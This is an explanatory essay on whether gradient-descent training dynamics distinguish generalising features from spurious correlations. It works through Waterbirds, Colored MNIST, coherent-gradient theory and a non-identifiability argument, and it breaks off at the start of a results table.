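# Whether training dynamics distinguish generalising features from spurious correlations

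## What gradient descent optimises, and the three kinds of feature it can pick up

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label such as "cow". Developers train the network on examples whose labels they already know, rather than writing the labelling rule themselves. They measure how far the network's answers are from those labels and adjust the weights in many small steps that bring the answers closer. "Training dynamics" means the whole course of these adjustments, including which patterns the network comes to use, in what order, and how strongly it relies on them.

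Networks trained in this way usually do well on new inputs that resemble the training examples, but often do badly once conditions change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can fit its training data by classing green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach, where the animal's shape would still have been a reliable guide to the label. A developer who could tell from the training process whether a network was learning the animal's shape or the colour of the ground would not have to wait for such a failure to find out.

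### The objective and the update

Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. Write $h(x; w)$ for the network's output on input $x$ when its weights are $w$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that is large when output and label disagree and close to zero when they match. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training principle, looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, call that average the empirical risk. With $f_i(w)$ standing for the loss on example $i$, that is, for $\ell(h(x_i; w), y_i)$, it comes to

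$$R_n(w) = \frac{f_1(w) + f_2(w) + \dots + f_n(w)}{n}.$$

What developers actually want to be low is the average loss over everything the network might meet, which they call the expected risk or population risk:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(x; w), y)].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over the probability distribution that produces inputs and labels. We only have a sample from that distribution, so we use $R_n$ in place of $R$, but $R_n$ can be a very poor estimate of $R$. Bottou and colleagues describe a function that memorises the training examples, returning the stored label for any input in the training set and an arbitrary answer for any other. It has zero training error but is useless on new inputs.

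Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to lower $R_n$. In its simplest form, each step picks one training example $i_k$ at random and computes the gradient of the loss on that example, meaning the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The step then moves the weights a small distance $\alpha_k$ the other way:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \nabla f_{i_k}(w_k).$$

In practice each step averages the gradient over a random batch of examples, often a hundred or so. Any single step is noisy, but on average the steps follow the gradient of $R_n$.

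This reasoning assumes that the training examples and the inputs the network will later receive are drawn independently from the same distribution. Otherwise, a low $R_n$ is weak evidence that $R$ is low. Arjovsky and colleagues credit the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani with calling this assumption "the big lie in machine learning". Developers often make the assumption true through how they prepare the data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, whose makers took digits from different writers under different conditions and shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes. Shuffling discarded the information about which patterns stay the same from writer to writer. The inputs a network receives in use are not shuffled this way.

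### Three kinds of feature in one set of bird pictures

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an image dataset that researchers still use as a standard test case. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Among the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

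A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute and use to predict the label. The bird itself, with its bill, feet and plumage, is a core feature because its relation to the label holds in the training data and in the conditions where someone will use the network. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training images but not in the balanced test images. A scratch across the corner of one photograph would be an idiosyncratic feature, because a network could use it to reproduce that image's label but not to predict the label of any other image.

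Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) put all three kinds of feature into a small mathematical model in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Each input has a core part centred on the label, a spurious part centred on a second attribute, and a long vector of random noise that differs between examples. The second attribute matches the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. This share of matches is the spurious feature's agreement rate, which is 0.95 in Waterbirds.

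The same-distribution assumption gives little protection against a spurious feature. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Bottou and colleagues quote, if a rule is fixed in advance and tested on 4,795 independent examples, there is a 95% probability that its measured accuracy is within about two percentage points of its accuracy on the whole source. The background rule would therefore be about as accurate on new images from the same source, but it is right on only half of the balanced test images.

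To reveal such failures, researchers split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "majority groups" for those in which the spurious attribute matches the label, and "minority groups" for the rest. The majority groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while the minority groups consist of 56 waterbirds on land and roughly 180 landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

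Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, by ERM with ordinary settings. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average stayed high because they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

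Worst-group accuracy varies with how developers choose among training runs. Bayat and colleagues list 72.6% for ERM when developers know the groups in a separate validation set and can use them to choose a run, and 66.4% when they do not. Accuracy has not improved much for this kind of network since. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 70.8% for ERM with a ResNet-50. Larger pretrained networks can do far better, partly because of how the pictures are framed. *$A^2$* (2026) reports 94.9% for the 1.1-billion-parameter image network DINOv2 when it receives only the centre of each image, and attributes the good result to the birds' usual position in the middle of Waterbirds pictures.

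### What makes a feature spurious

The pixels alone don't show that the background is spurious, because that depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if the task were to sort the same bird pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The correlation can also hold outside the dataset, since real waterbirds spend more time on water. The survey calls such correlations world-induced and distinguishes them from sampling-induced ones, which come from how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

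The most useful definition of a spurious correlation for studying training takes into account where the network will be used. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a feature is spurious then depends on data the network has not seen, and can change when the network moves to a new setting.

Statisticians, by contrast, call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Few machine-learning authors use this causal sense. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that relied on causal definitions. In 126 papers, a correlation was considered spurious because it does not generalise, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task (a paper could fall into more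 than one category).

The causal and use-relative senses often agree, because causal relations tend to survive changes of circumstance, but a feature can be spurious in the causal sense and core in the use-relative sense. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night and the range of the tides. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon drives both. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable, and a model that predicts tidal range from brightness might do fairly well. Brightness is therefore a core feature in the use-relative sense as long as the moon is the main source of light at night.

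Definitions also differ on how well a spurious attribute can predict the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects this kind of definition because a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. The objection seems right. If a spurious feature predicted nothing in training, no training procedure would favour it, so it would do no harm.

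*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together work that had gone on separately under such headings as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, and proposed "shortcut learning" as the common term. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was in fact reading the questioners' faces.) A spurious feature in the data becomes a shortcut only when a trained model relies on it.

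### Colored MNIST

The core feature predicts the label perfectly in Waterbirds, but not in Colored MNIST, a second standard test case designed by Arjovsky and colleagues. They gave the handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The training data come from two environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the test environment it agrees only 10% of the time, so a colour rule learned in training gives the wrong label for 90% of the test digits.

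A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The same kind of network trained on grey digits, without colour, scored 73.0% on the test. Variants of this setup are still in use, including one in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), which adds a watermark from an environment-specific set to each image to study features that carry information about where an example came from.

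### The pull on a single weight

Logistic regression, about the simplest classifier that gradient descent can train, shows exactly what the first step responds to. Code the label $y$ as $+1$ for waterbird and $-1$ for landbird. Code each feature the same way, so that the background feature is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results to get $h$, and predicts the sign of $h$. With the usual log-loss, $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-yh})$, the derivative with respect to one weight is

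$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = -\frac{y\,x_j}{1 + e^{yh}}.$$

Start with all weights at zero. Then $h = 0$, the denominator is 2, and the average over the training set is

$$\frac{\partial R_n}{\partial w_j} = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_{ij}.$$

The gradient is minus one half times the average of label times feature. Each product $y_i x_{ij}$ is $+1$ when feature and label agree and $-1$ when they disagree, so a feature with agreement rate $a$ has an average product of $a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, the weight receives an upward pull of

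$$\frac{2a - 1}{2}.$$

A perfect core feature gets 0.5, and a spurious feature with $a = 0.9$ gets 0.4. The background in Waterbirds gets 0.45. In Colored MNIST the spurious feature gets the higher value, because the digit's shape gets 0.25 and its colour gets 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the environment.

The pull on a feature's weight depends only on how often the feature agrees with the label, not on why it agrees. Suppose a detector for webbed feet matches the label in 95% of training images, as the background does. Both weights then receive the same pull of 0.45, even though feet are part of the bird and the background is not. If the background's agreement rate rises to 1, its pull equals that of the bird.

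Experiments at that extreme show how much accuracy depends on the few exceptions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy under ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4% when the minority groups were removed from the training set. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), the accuracy of a network pretrained on captioned images fell from 73.9% to 18.7% when the agreement rate rose from 0.95 to 1.

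The calculation is exact only for the first step of a very simple model. Once the weights leave zero, the factor $1/(1 + e^{yh})$ shrinks for examples that the model already gets right and grows for those it gets wrong, so the gradient for one feature's weight depends on how well the model already fits the examples using the other features. Equal coding also puts all features on the same scale and supplies them directly as inputs. A deep network has to compute its features from pixels, and tends to use the easily computed ones first, which is known as simplicity bias. This matters for Waterbirds, where the formula alone gives the bird a slightly larger weight than the background. But even in a deep network, each ERM gradient depends only on the training inputs, their labels and the current weights, not on the conditions in which the model will be used.

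### Two questions in one

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network might learn by the tests they pass. In their toy example the task is to tell stars from moons. In the training images stars always stand at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions, did very well on new images of the same sort, and dropped to guessing once position no longer went with shape. Applied to features, their scheme has two boundaries:

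| Kind of feature | Example in Waterbirds | Predicts labels of new images from the same source | Predicts labels in the conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | the bird | yes | yes |
| Spurious | the background | yes | no, or not in the same way |
| Idiosyncratic | a scratch on one photograph | no | no |

The question of whether training dynamics distinguish generalising features from spurious correlations has two parts, which need separate answers. The first is whether gradient descent treats patterns that many examples share differently from details that fit only one or a few. The second is whether, among the shared patterns, it treats core features differently from spurious ones. The word "generalise" blurs the two, because a background rule also generalises to new pictures from the same source. Answering yes to the first question doesn't help answer the second. In Waterbirds, about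 4,550 of the 4,795 training images share the link between bird and background, so whatever favours shared patterns over details of a few images will favour that link too.

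## How gradient descent favours patterns shared across examples over memorised ones

Gradient descent treats patterns shared by many examples differently from details that fit only one or a few. This is not guaranteed, because large networks can memorise their whole training set. The evidence comes mainly from comparing training on real data with training on random data.

### Networks can memorise random labels

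Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks on a copy with every training label replaced by a random one and nothing else changed. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the real labels and 9.78%, about the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

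Networks trained on data with some labels randomised still fitted every training example, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were evidently learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the rest.

This result undercut the standard explanation of why trained models work on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the learner chooses from a set of functions with limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could fit arbitrary labels, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for them. Capacity also can't explain why the same network had a gap of about 14 percentage points on real labels and 90 on random ones. Weight decay, a common training technique that pulls all weights towards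 zero, doesn't explain it either. The small Inception network still fitted the random labels with weight decay switched on, and its test accuracy on real labels was 86.03% with weight decay and almost the same without it.

Gradient descent itself helps networks generalise in at least some cases. To test whether gradient descent matters, researchers have drawn weights at random until a set fits the training examples. If most weight settings that fit real data also work on new data, these networks should generalise about as well as trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reports that earlier experiments disagreed about whether they do, and proves that in some cases they generalise worse.

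### How shared gradients add up

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that gradient descent favours shared patterns because of how the gradients of different examples combine. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) developed this idea into a theory in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. They compare gradient descent to building a decision tree, which sorts examples by the features they share and gives an example its own branch only when it finds no shared features. Such a tree can also memorise random labels, and this is not generally considered mysterious.

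Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on example $i$. Each step moves the weights against the average of these gradients. Examples affect one another only through this average, so any tendency to pick up shared patterns has to arise there. Chatterjee's illustration has two examples, $a$ and $b$, each with two equally good ways to lower its loss. One way is common to both and has gradient $g_{ab}$. The other is peculiar to each example, with gradients $g_{a1}$ and $g_{b1}$ at right angles to each other. The sum is

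$$g = g_{a1} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b1}.$$

A gradient direction shared by two examples is twice as strong as a direction that helps only one of them, so the weights move twice as far along it. If a thousand examples shared it, it would be a thousand times as strong. Chatterjee calls gradients coherent when they reinforce one another in this way.

Algorithmic stability, a concept that Bousquet and Elisseeff analysed in 2002, connects this preference for shared patterns to performance on new data. A learning procedure is stable if swapping one training example for another from the same source barely changes the resulting model. Stable procedures have a small gap between training and test loss, because if the model would have been nearly the same without a given example, its loss on that example is close to its loss on one it has never seen. Removing a training example eliminates any direction that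 only that example supports, but a direction that a thousand examples support remains.

### The six-feature example

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the theory with a linear model with six input features and six weights. They fit it to four training examples and hold out a fifth for testing. In the "real" dataset, the sixth feature always matches the label, and each example also has one feature that no other example has. The "random" dataset is the same except that the sixth feature is always zero.

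| Example | Input in the "real" dataset | Input in the "random" dataset | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 (test) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |

The model's output is $w \cdot x$, the sum of each feature times its weight, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$. The downhill direction for one example is then $(y - w \cdot x)\,x$, the remaining error times the input. All weights start at zero, so in the real dataset the first example pushes along (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the second along (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and so on. The average push is

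$$\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

The shared component is four times as strong as any idiosyncratic one. The four examples are symmetrical, so their remaining errors stay equal in size and the ratio holds throughout training. The model fits an example once that example's idiosyncratic weight and the shared weight add up to 1, which happens when they reach 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. It then outputs −0.8 on the test example, close to the correct −1. In the random dataset, only the idiosyncratic weights can grow. Each reaches 1, and the model outputs 0 on the test example.

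Both models fit their training data perfectly. The memorising weights from the random dataset would also fit the real one, but gradient descent on the real dataset doesn't reach them. The model trained on the real dataset is also more stable when the first example is removed. Its shared weight falls only from 0.8 to 0.75, so its output on the missing example drops from 1 to 0.75, whereas the output of the model trained on the random dataset drops from 1 to 0.

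Adding a layer strengthens the effect. Suppose the model multiplies each feature by two weights in a row instead of one. Each weight's gradient is then proportional to the other weight, so a pair that has grown a little grows faster. If all weights start at 0.01 and the steps are small, the product of the two weights ends near 0.999 for the shared feature and near 0.001 for each idiosyncratic one.

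### Measuring coherence

To test the theory on real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski needed a number for how well gradients agree. They define coherence, $\alpha$ (unrelated to the step size $\alpha_k$ used earlier), as

$$\alpha = \frac{\left\lVert \text{average of the } g_i \right\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert g_i \rVert^2}.$$

The numerator is proportional to how much a small step lowers the average loss. The denominator is proportional to how much the loss would fall if each example had its own separate step. The ratio is 1 when all gradients are identical and $1/n$ when $n$ gradients are all at right angles. The product $n\alpha$ is easier to interpret because it is roughly how many examples a given example helps with each step, counting itself. In the real toy dataset the numerator is $4 \times \frac{1}{16} + 1 = \frac54$ and the denominator is 2, so $\alpha = \frac58$ and $n\alpha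 = 2.5$. Each example helps itself fully and the three others by half. In the random dataset $n\alpha = 1$.

Chatterjee and Zielinski then trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a version with the images replaced by random noise. They measured coherence on samples of 50,000 examples. On real images, $n\alpha$ started near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1 once the network had fitted its examples. On noise, it usually stayed below 5. Both networks ended with almost perfect training accuracy, but only the one with higher coherence did well on test images.

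The separation between real images and noise is less clear for AlexNet, an older image network, where $n\alpha$ reached 40 even on noise. The peak on real images was more than twice as high and came earlier, but a reading of 40 would not have shown which dataset the network was training on. On noise, coherence was about 1 in the first layer and high in the last ones. The network was apparently memorising in the first layer, but the average over all layers hid this. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the whole-network measure "a rather blunt instrument".

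They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss. Hardt, Recht and Singer had earlier shown that SGD is stable if training is so short that no single example has much influence. That argument can't explain the difference between real and random data, because a network that has memorised random labels has trained long enough for single examples to matter. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore put coherence into the bound. For $T$ training steps,

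$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac{L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\,\sqrt{2\,(1-\alpha_{t-1})}\ \prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, $\alpha_{t-1}$ is the coherence just before that step, $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with them. The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. When a batch contains that example, the runs drift apart by an amount that depends on how much the gradients of its two versions differ, and high coherence keeps that difference small. The product on the right describes how an early drift grows during later steps, so coherence matters more early in training.

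The theorem supports the theory's logic but can't predict an actual generalisation gap, and the paper that proves it describes the bound as extremely loose. In the ImageNet measurements, which use a sample of 50,000, an $n\alpha$ of 40 means that $\alpha$ is 0.0008, and an $n\alpha$ of 5 means that it is 0.0001. The square root in the bound is 1.4136 for the first and 1.4141 for the second, so the coherence term is practically the same for a network that generalises and one that has memorised noise.

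### Removing the weak directions

Interventions give stronger evidence than the bound. If directions that few examples support cause memorisation, suppressing them should prevent it. Chatterjee tested this by clipping gradients. For each weight, he cut back the most extreme values among the 100 examples in a batch before averaging. He and Zielinski report that on MNIST digits with partly random labels, clipping the eight highest and eight lowest values left the network largely unable to fit the wrong labels, whereas ordinary SGD fitted nearly all of them.

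Clipping takes too much computation for large networks, so the ImageNet experiments instead used, for each weight, the median of the average gradients from three small batches. A direction that comes from one example appears in only one of the three batches, so the median discards it. When all the images were noise, the network learned nothing. When half were noise, it learned the real images but not the noise, while ordinary averaging fitted both. The gap between training and test accuracy fell from 77.13 to 25.90 percentage points.

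Most of that fall in the gap between training and test accuracy came from lower training accuracy. With ordinary averaging, the network reached about 100% on the training set, so its test accuracy was about 23%. With the median, it stayed below 50% on the training set, so its test accuracy was at most about 24%. The experiment is good evidence that weak directions carry memorisation, but it gives little reason to think that removing them makes a network much more accurate on new images. On the unaltered ImageNet data, the gap shrank only from 47.15 to 43.34 points.

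Chatterjee also tested the theory without changing the algorithm, by randomly reassigning the labels of between 25% and 100% of the MNIST training examples. Whenever the training set contained both correctly labelled and mislabelled examples, the network learned the correctly labelled ones faster. The theory predicts this because correctly labelled sevens have something in common and mislabelled digits mostly don't. The theory also explains why stopping training early helps when labels are noisy. Coherence was also higher among the correctly labelled images in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with half its labels randomised.

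An example might instead be easy to learn because of something in the image itself. To check, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on one image at a time, using 500 images that networks reliably learn early and 500 that they learn late. The early ones took 43.12 steps on average and the late ones 40.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. Networks learned the easy images faster only when many of them were in the training set together.

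### Where coherence and generalisation come apart

Chatterjee and Zielinski acknowledge that a network can generalise well with low coherence if it trains on very many examples or only briefly, and that high coherence in one part of a network doesn't guarantee generalisation. In another of their toy models, one hidden unit receives the shared feature and a second receives only idiosyncratic features. The weights from both units to the output have a perfect coherence of 1, because by the time a memorised answer reaches the second layer, it is right for every training example, just as a real pattern would be.

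Their evidence came entirely from image networks, but later work has found related effects elsewhere. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) varied the size of the starting weights and found that gradient alignment within each class tracked generalisation on small image datasets. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) studied training with steps almost too large for the loss to keep falling, which gives some groups of examples an advantage. The advantage collapsed when the experimenters shifted a group's examples by the same distance as before but in random directions, so it depended on agreement between gradients as well as their size.

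Examples that share a pattern don't always produce similar gradients. In *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict how a simulated fluid will move. The same equation governs the fluid at every moment and from every starting condition, but gradients from one moment had little effect on predictions for distant moments, and gradients from one class of starting conditions had almost no effect on predictions for the others. The networks achieved low error on single steps by learning many local rules. How well gradients align across examples depends on what the network currently computes from its inputs, so gradient descent can miss a regularity that every example obeys.

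Networks do not always learn shared patterns before they memorise examples. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that most memorisation mechanisms in language models form early, in parallel with generalisation. Small networks that show grokking memorise first and generalise much later.

Learning from weak directions can also be useful. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites work by Feldman and others arguing that when data contain many rare types, a network has to memorise some examples to do well on new ones. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) similarly concludes that memorising difficult real examples may improve generalisation. Rare but genuine examples and mislabelled ones both have weak gradients because few other examples support them.

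### Adding a spurious feature to the toy example

The theory concerns how many examples share a feature, and a spurious feature can be widely shared. To see what follows, add a seventh feature to the real toy dataset. Let it match the label in the first three training examples and be zero in the fourth, like a background that appears in most pictures of a class. The average push at the start becomes

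$$\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ 1,\ \tfrac34\right).$$

The weight on the spurious feature receives three times the gradient of the weight on an idiosyncratic one. When a linear model's weights start at zero, gradient descent with small steps leads to the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here, that solution gives the core feature a weight of 0.64 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.27. Removing one of the three examples that contain the spurious feature lowers its weight only to 0.25.

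The table shows the effect on a fifth example, once with the spurious feature matching the label as in training and once with it reversed. Each score is the model's output times the correct label, so 1 is perfect and 0 carries no information.

| Training examples with the spurious feature | $n\alpha$ at the start | Core weight | Spurious weight | Score, feature as in training | Score, feature reversed |
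|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three of four | 2.64 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Three of four, median gradient | 2.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0 |

Adding the spurious feature raises coherence and improves the score on new examples of the same kind, as the theory predicts, but it more than halves the score when the feature's correlation with the label reverses. Coherence predicts how well a model will transfer to more data from the same source, but not whether a shared feature will keep the same relationship to the label under new conditions.

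The median gradient makes the problem worse. It removes the idiosyncratic features as intended, but it also treats the fourth example, the only one without the spurious feature, as an outlier. The model stops learning when that example is only half fitted, and it relies equally on the core and spurious features. Waterbirds has so few training images of waterbirds on land that a robust average might well discard much of the evidence against the background rule.

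An example that contradicts a spurious feature reduces its final weight more than one that lacks the feature. If the seventh feature points the wrong way in the fourth example, its first push is still twice that of an idiosyncratic feature, but its final weight is only about 0.10. This result depends on a core feature that is always right. In Colored MNIST, the digit's colour matches the label more often than its shape does, so the feedback between layers that amplifies the most widely shared feature is likely to amplify colour.

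The theorem and the experiments with random data aren't meant to cover such a change of conditions. The bound applies to test examples from the same distribution as the training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but note that the puzzle of why networks generalise isn't about whether it holds. In the last row of the table, the training set contains no exceptions, so the core and spurious features are identical columns of numbers and their weights receive identical gradients at every step. Swapping the two columns would leave the training set unchanged, so no measurement of the training run could show which of them will reverse. A more general proof extends this point beyond the toy model.

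## Why training data alone cannot show which shared feature is spurious

In the toy example, nothing could distinguish the core feature from the spurious one because their columns were identical. In real data the two usually differ, for instance in how often they match the label. A developer can then tell the features apart, but still can't tell which is spurious.

### Two worlds with the same training data

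In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with two imaginary data sources, or worlds. Both use a label with two values and the features of Colored MNIST, a digit's shape and its colour, but they differ in which feature is core.

In the shape world, shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is spurious, and matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST this way. In the colour world, colour matches the label 85% of the time in every environment, and shape is spurious, matching the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other.

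Shape and colour match the label independently, so their probabilities multiply. In the shape world, both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 in environment 1 and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in environment 2. Each environment supplies half of the training data, so the overall probability is the average, 0.6375. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Shape world, env. 1 | Shape world, env. 2 | Colour world, env. 1 | Colour world, env. 2 | Pooled data, either world |
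|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

All four environments differ, but the pooled data are identical, so a developer who receives the pooled examples without environment labels cannot tell which world produced them.

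Which world the data came from greatly affects a rule's accuracy once conditions change. The rule with the lowest training error follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, and is right 85% of the time. If the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time after training, the colour rule still scores 85% in the colour world but only 10% in the shape world. A rule that follows shape scores 75% in the shape world and 10% in the colour world.

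### The training runs are identical too

A training run depends on the training set $D$, the architecture, the training settings and a random seed $s$, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches. With the architecture and settings held fixed, the whole sequence of weights is a function of the other two:

$$(w_0, w_1, \dots, w_T) = F(D, s).$$

If the developer draws each training example independently from the pooled data, $D$ has the same probability distribution in both worlds, and the seed does not depend on which world it is. The sequence of weights therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does anything the developer could calculate from it, including the loss curve, the coherence of the gradients, the order in which the network learns the features and the activity of its hidden units. Training again with new seeds or on parts of the data doesn't help,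 because it only adds calculations on the same $D$.

A test that examines a training run and picks the spurious feature has the same probability $p$ of picking colour in the shape world and in the colour world. It is therefore right with probability $p$ in the shape world and $1-p$ in the colour world, an average of exactly one half. More data or a larger network wouldn't improve that average.

In the logistic regression from the first section, colour has a stronger initial pull than shape (0.35 compared with 0.25) and, with enough data, a larger final weight (about 1.73 compared with 1.10). A researcher could not conclude from these differences that colour is a shortcut, because the same thing happens when colour is the core feature.

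The argument requires shuffled data. If the examples arrived one environment at a time, the developer could see colour's agreement rate change partway through training in the shape world, and shape's agreement rate change in the colour world.

### The general theorem

In their Theorem 1, Lin and colleagues extend the example to any pooled distribution of inputs and labels produced by some set of core and spurious features. They show that another process produces exactly the same distribution but has a different set of core features, at least one of which was spurious in the original.

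The proof runs the process in a different order. In the simplest case there is one core feature $X_v$ and one spurious feature $X_s$. The new process first draws $X_s$, then draws the label $Y$ with the probabilities it has given $X_s$, and finally draws $X_v$ with the probabilities it has given the other two. The chain rule of probability guarantees that the result is the same:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

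In the new process the label depends directly on $X_s$, so $X_s$ is now the core feature, because the paper defines core features as the direct causes of the label. To turn the shape world into the colour world, for example, the new process draws a colour, then a label that matches the colour 85% of the time, then a shape that matches the label 75% of the time. If there are several core features, the proof makes only one of them spurious.

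Some of these alternative processes would be strange, but others are realistic. For Waterbirds, the reversed process is roughly what would have happened if annotators had sorted the pictures by habitat and got one in twenty wrong.

### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

To test this on images, Lin and colleagues built the colour world as a dataset called MCOLOR. It looks like Colored MNIST, but the label follows colour, and shape matches it only 10% of the time in the test environment. They compared four training methods on both datasets:

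- ERM trains on the pooled examples.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also receives the environment labels, and penalises a model whose outputs relate to the label differently in different environments.
- EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced, uses an ordinary trained model to divide the examples into artificial environments and then trains a new model with a method such as IRM.
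- LfF, from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trains one network to exaggerate whatever it learns early and a second network to concentrate on the examples that the first gets wrong.

The "oracle" in the table is ERM with access to the core feature only. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
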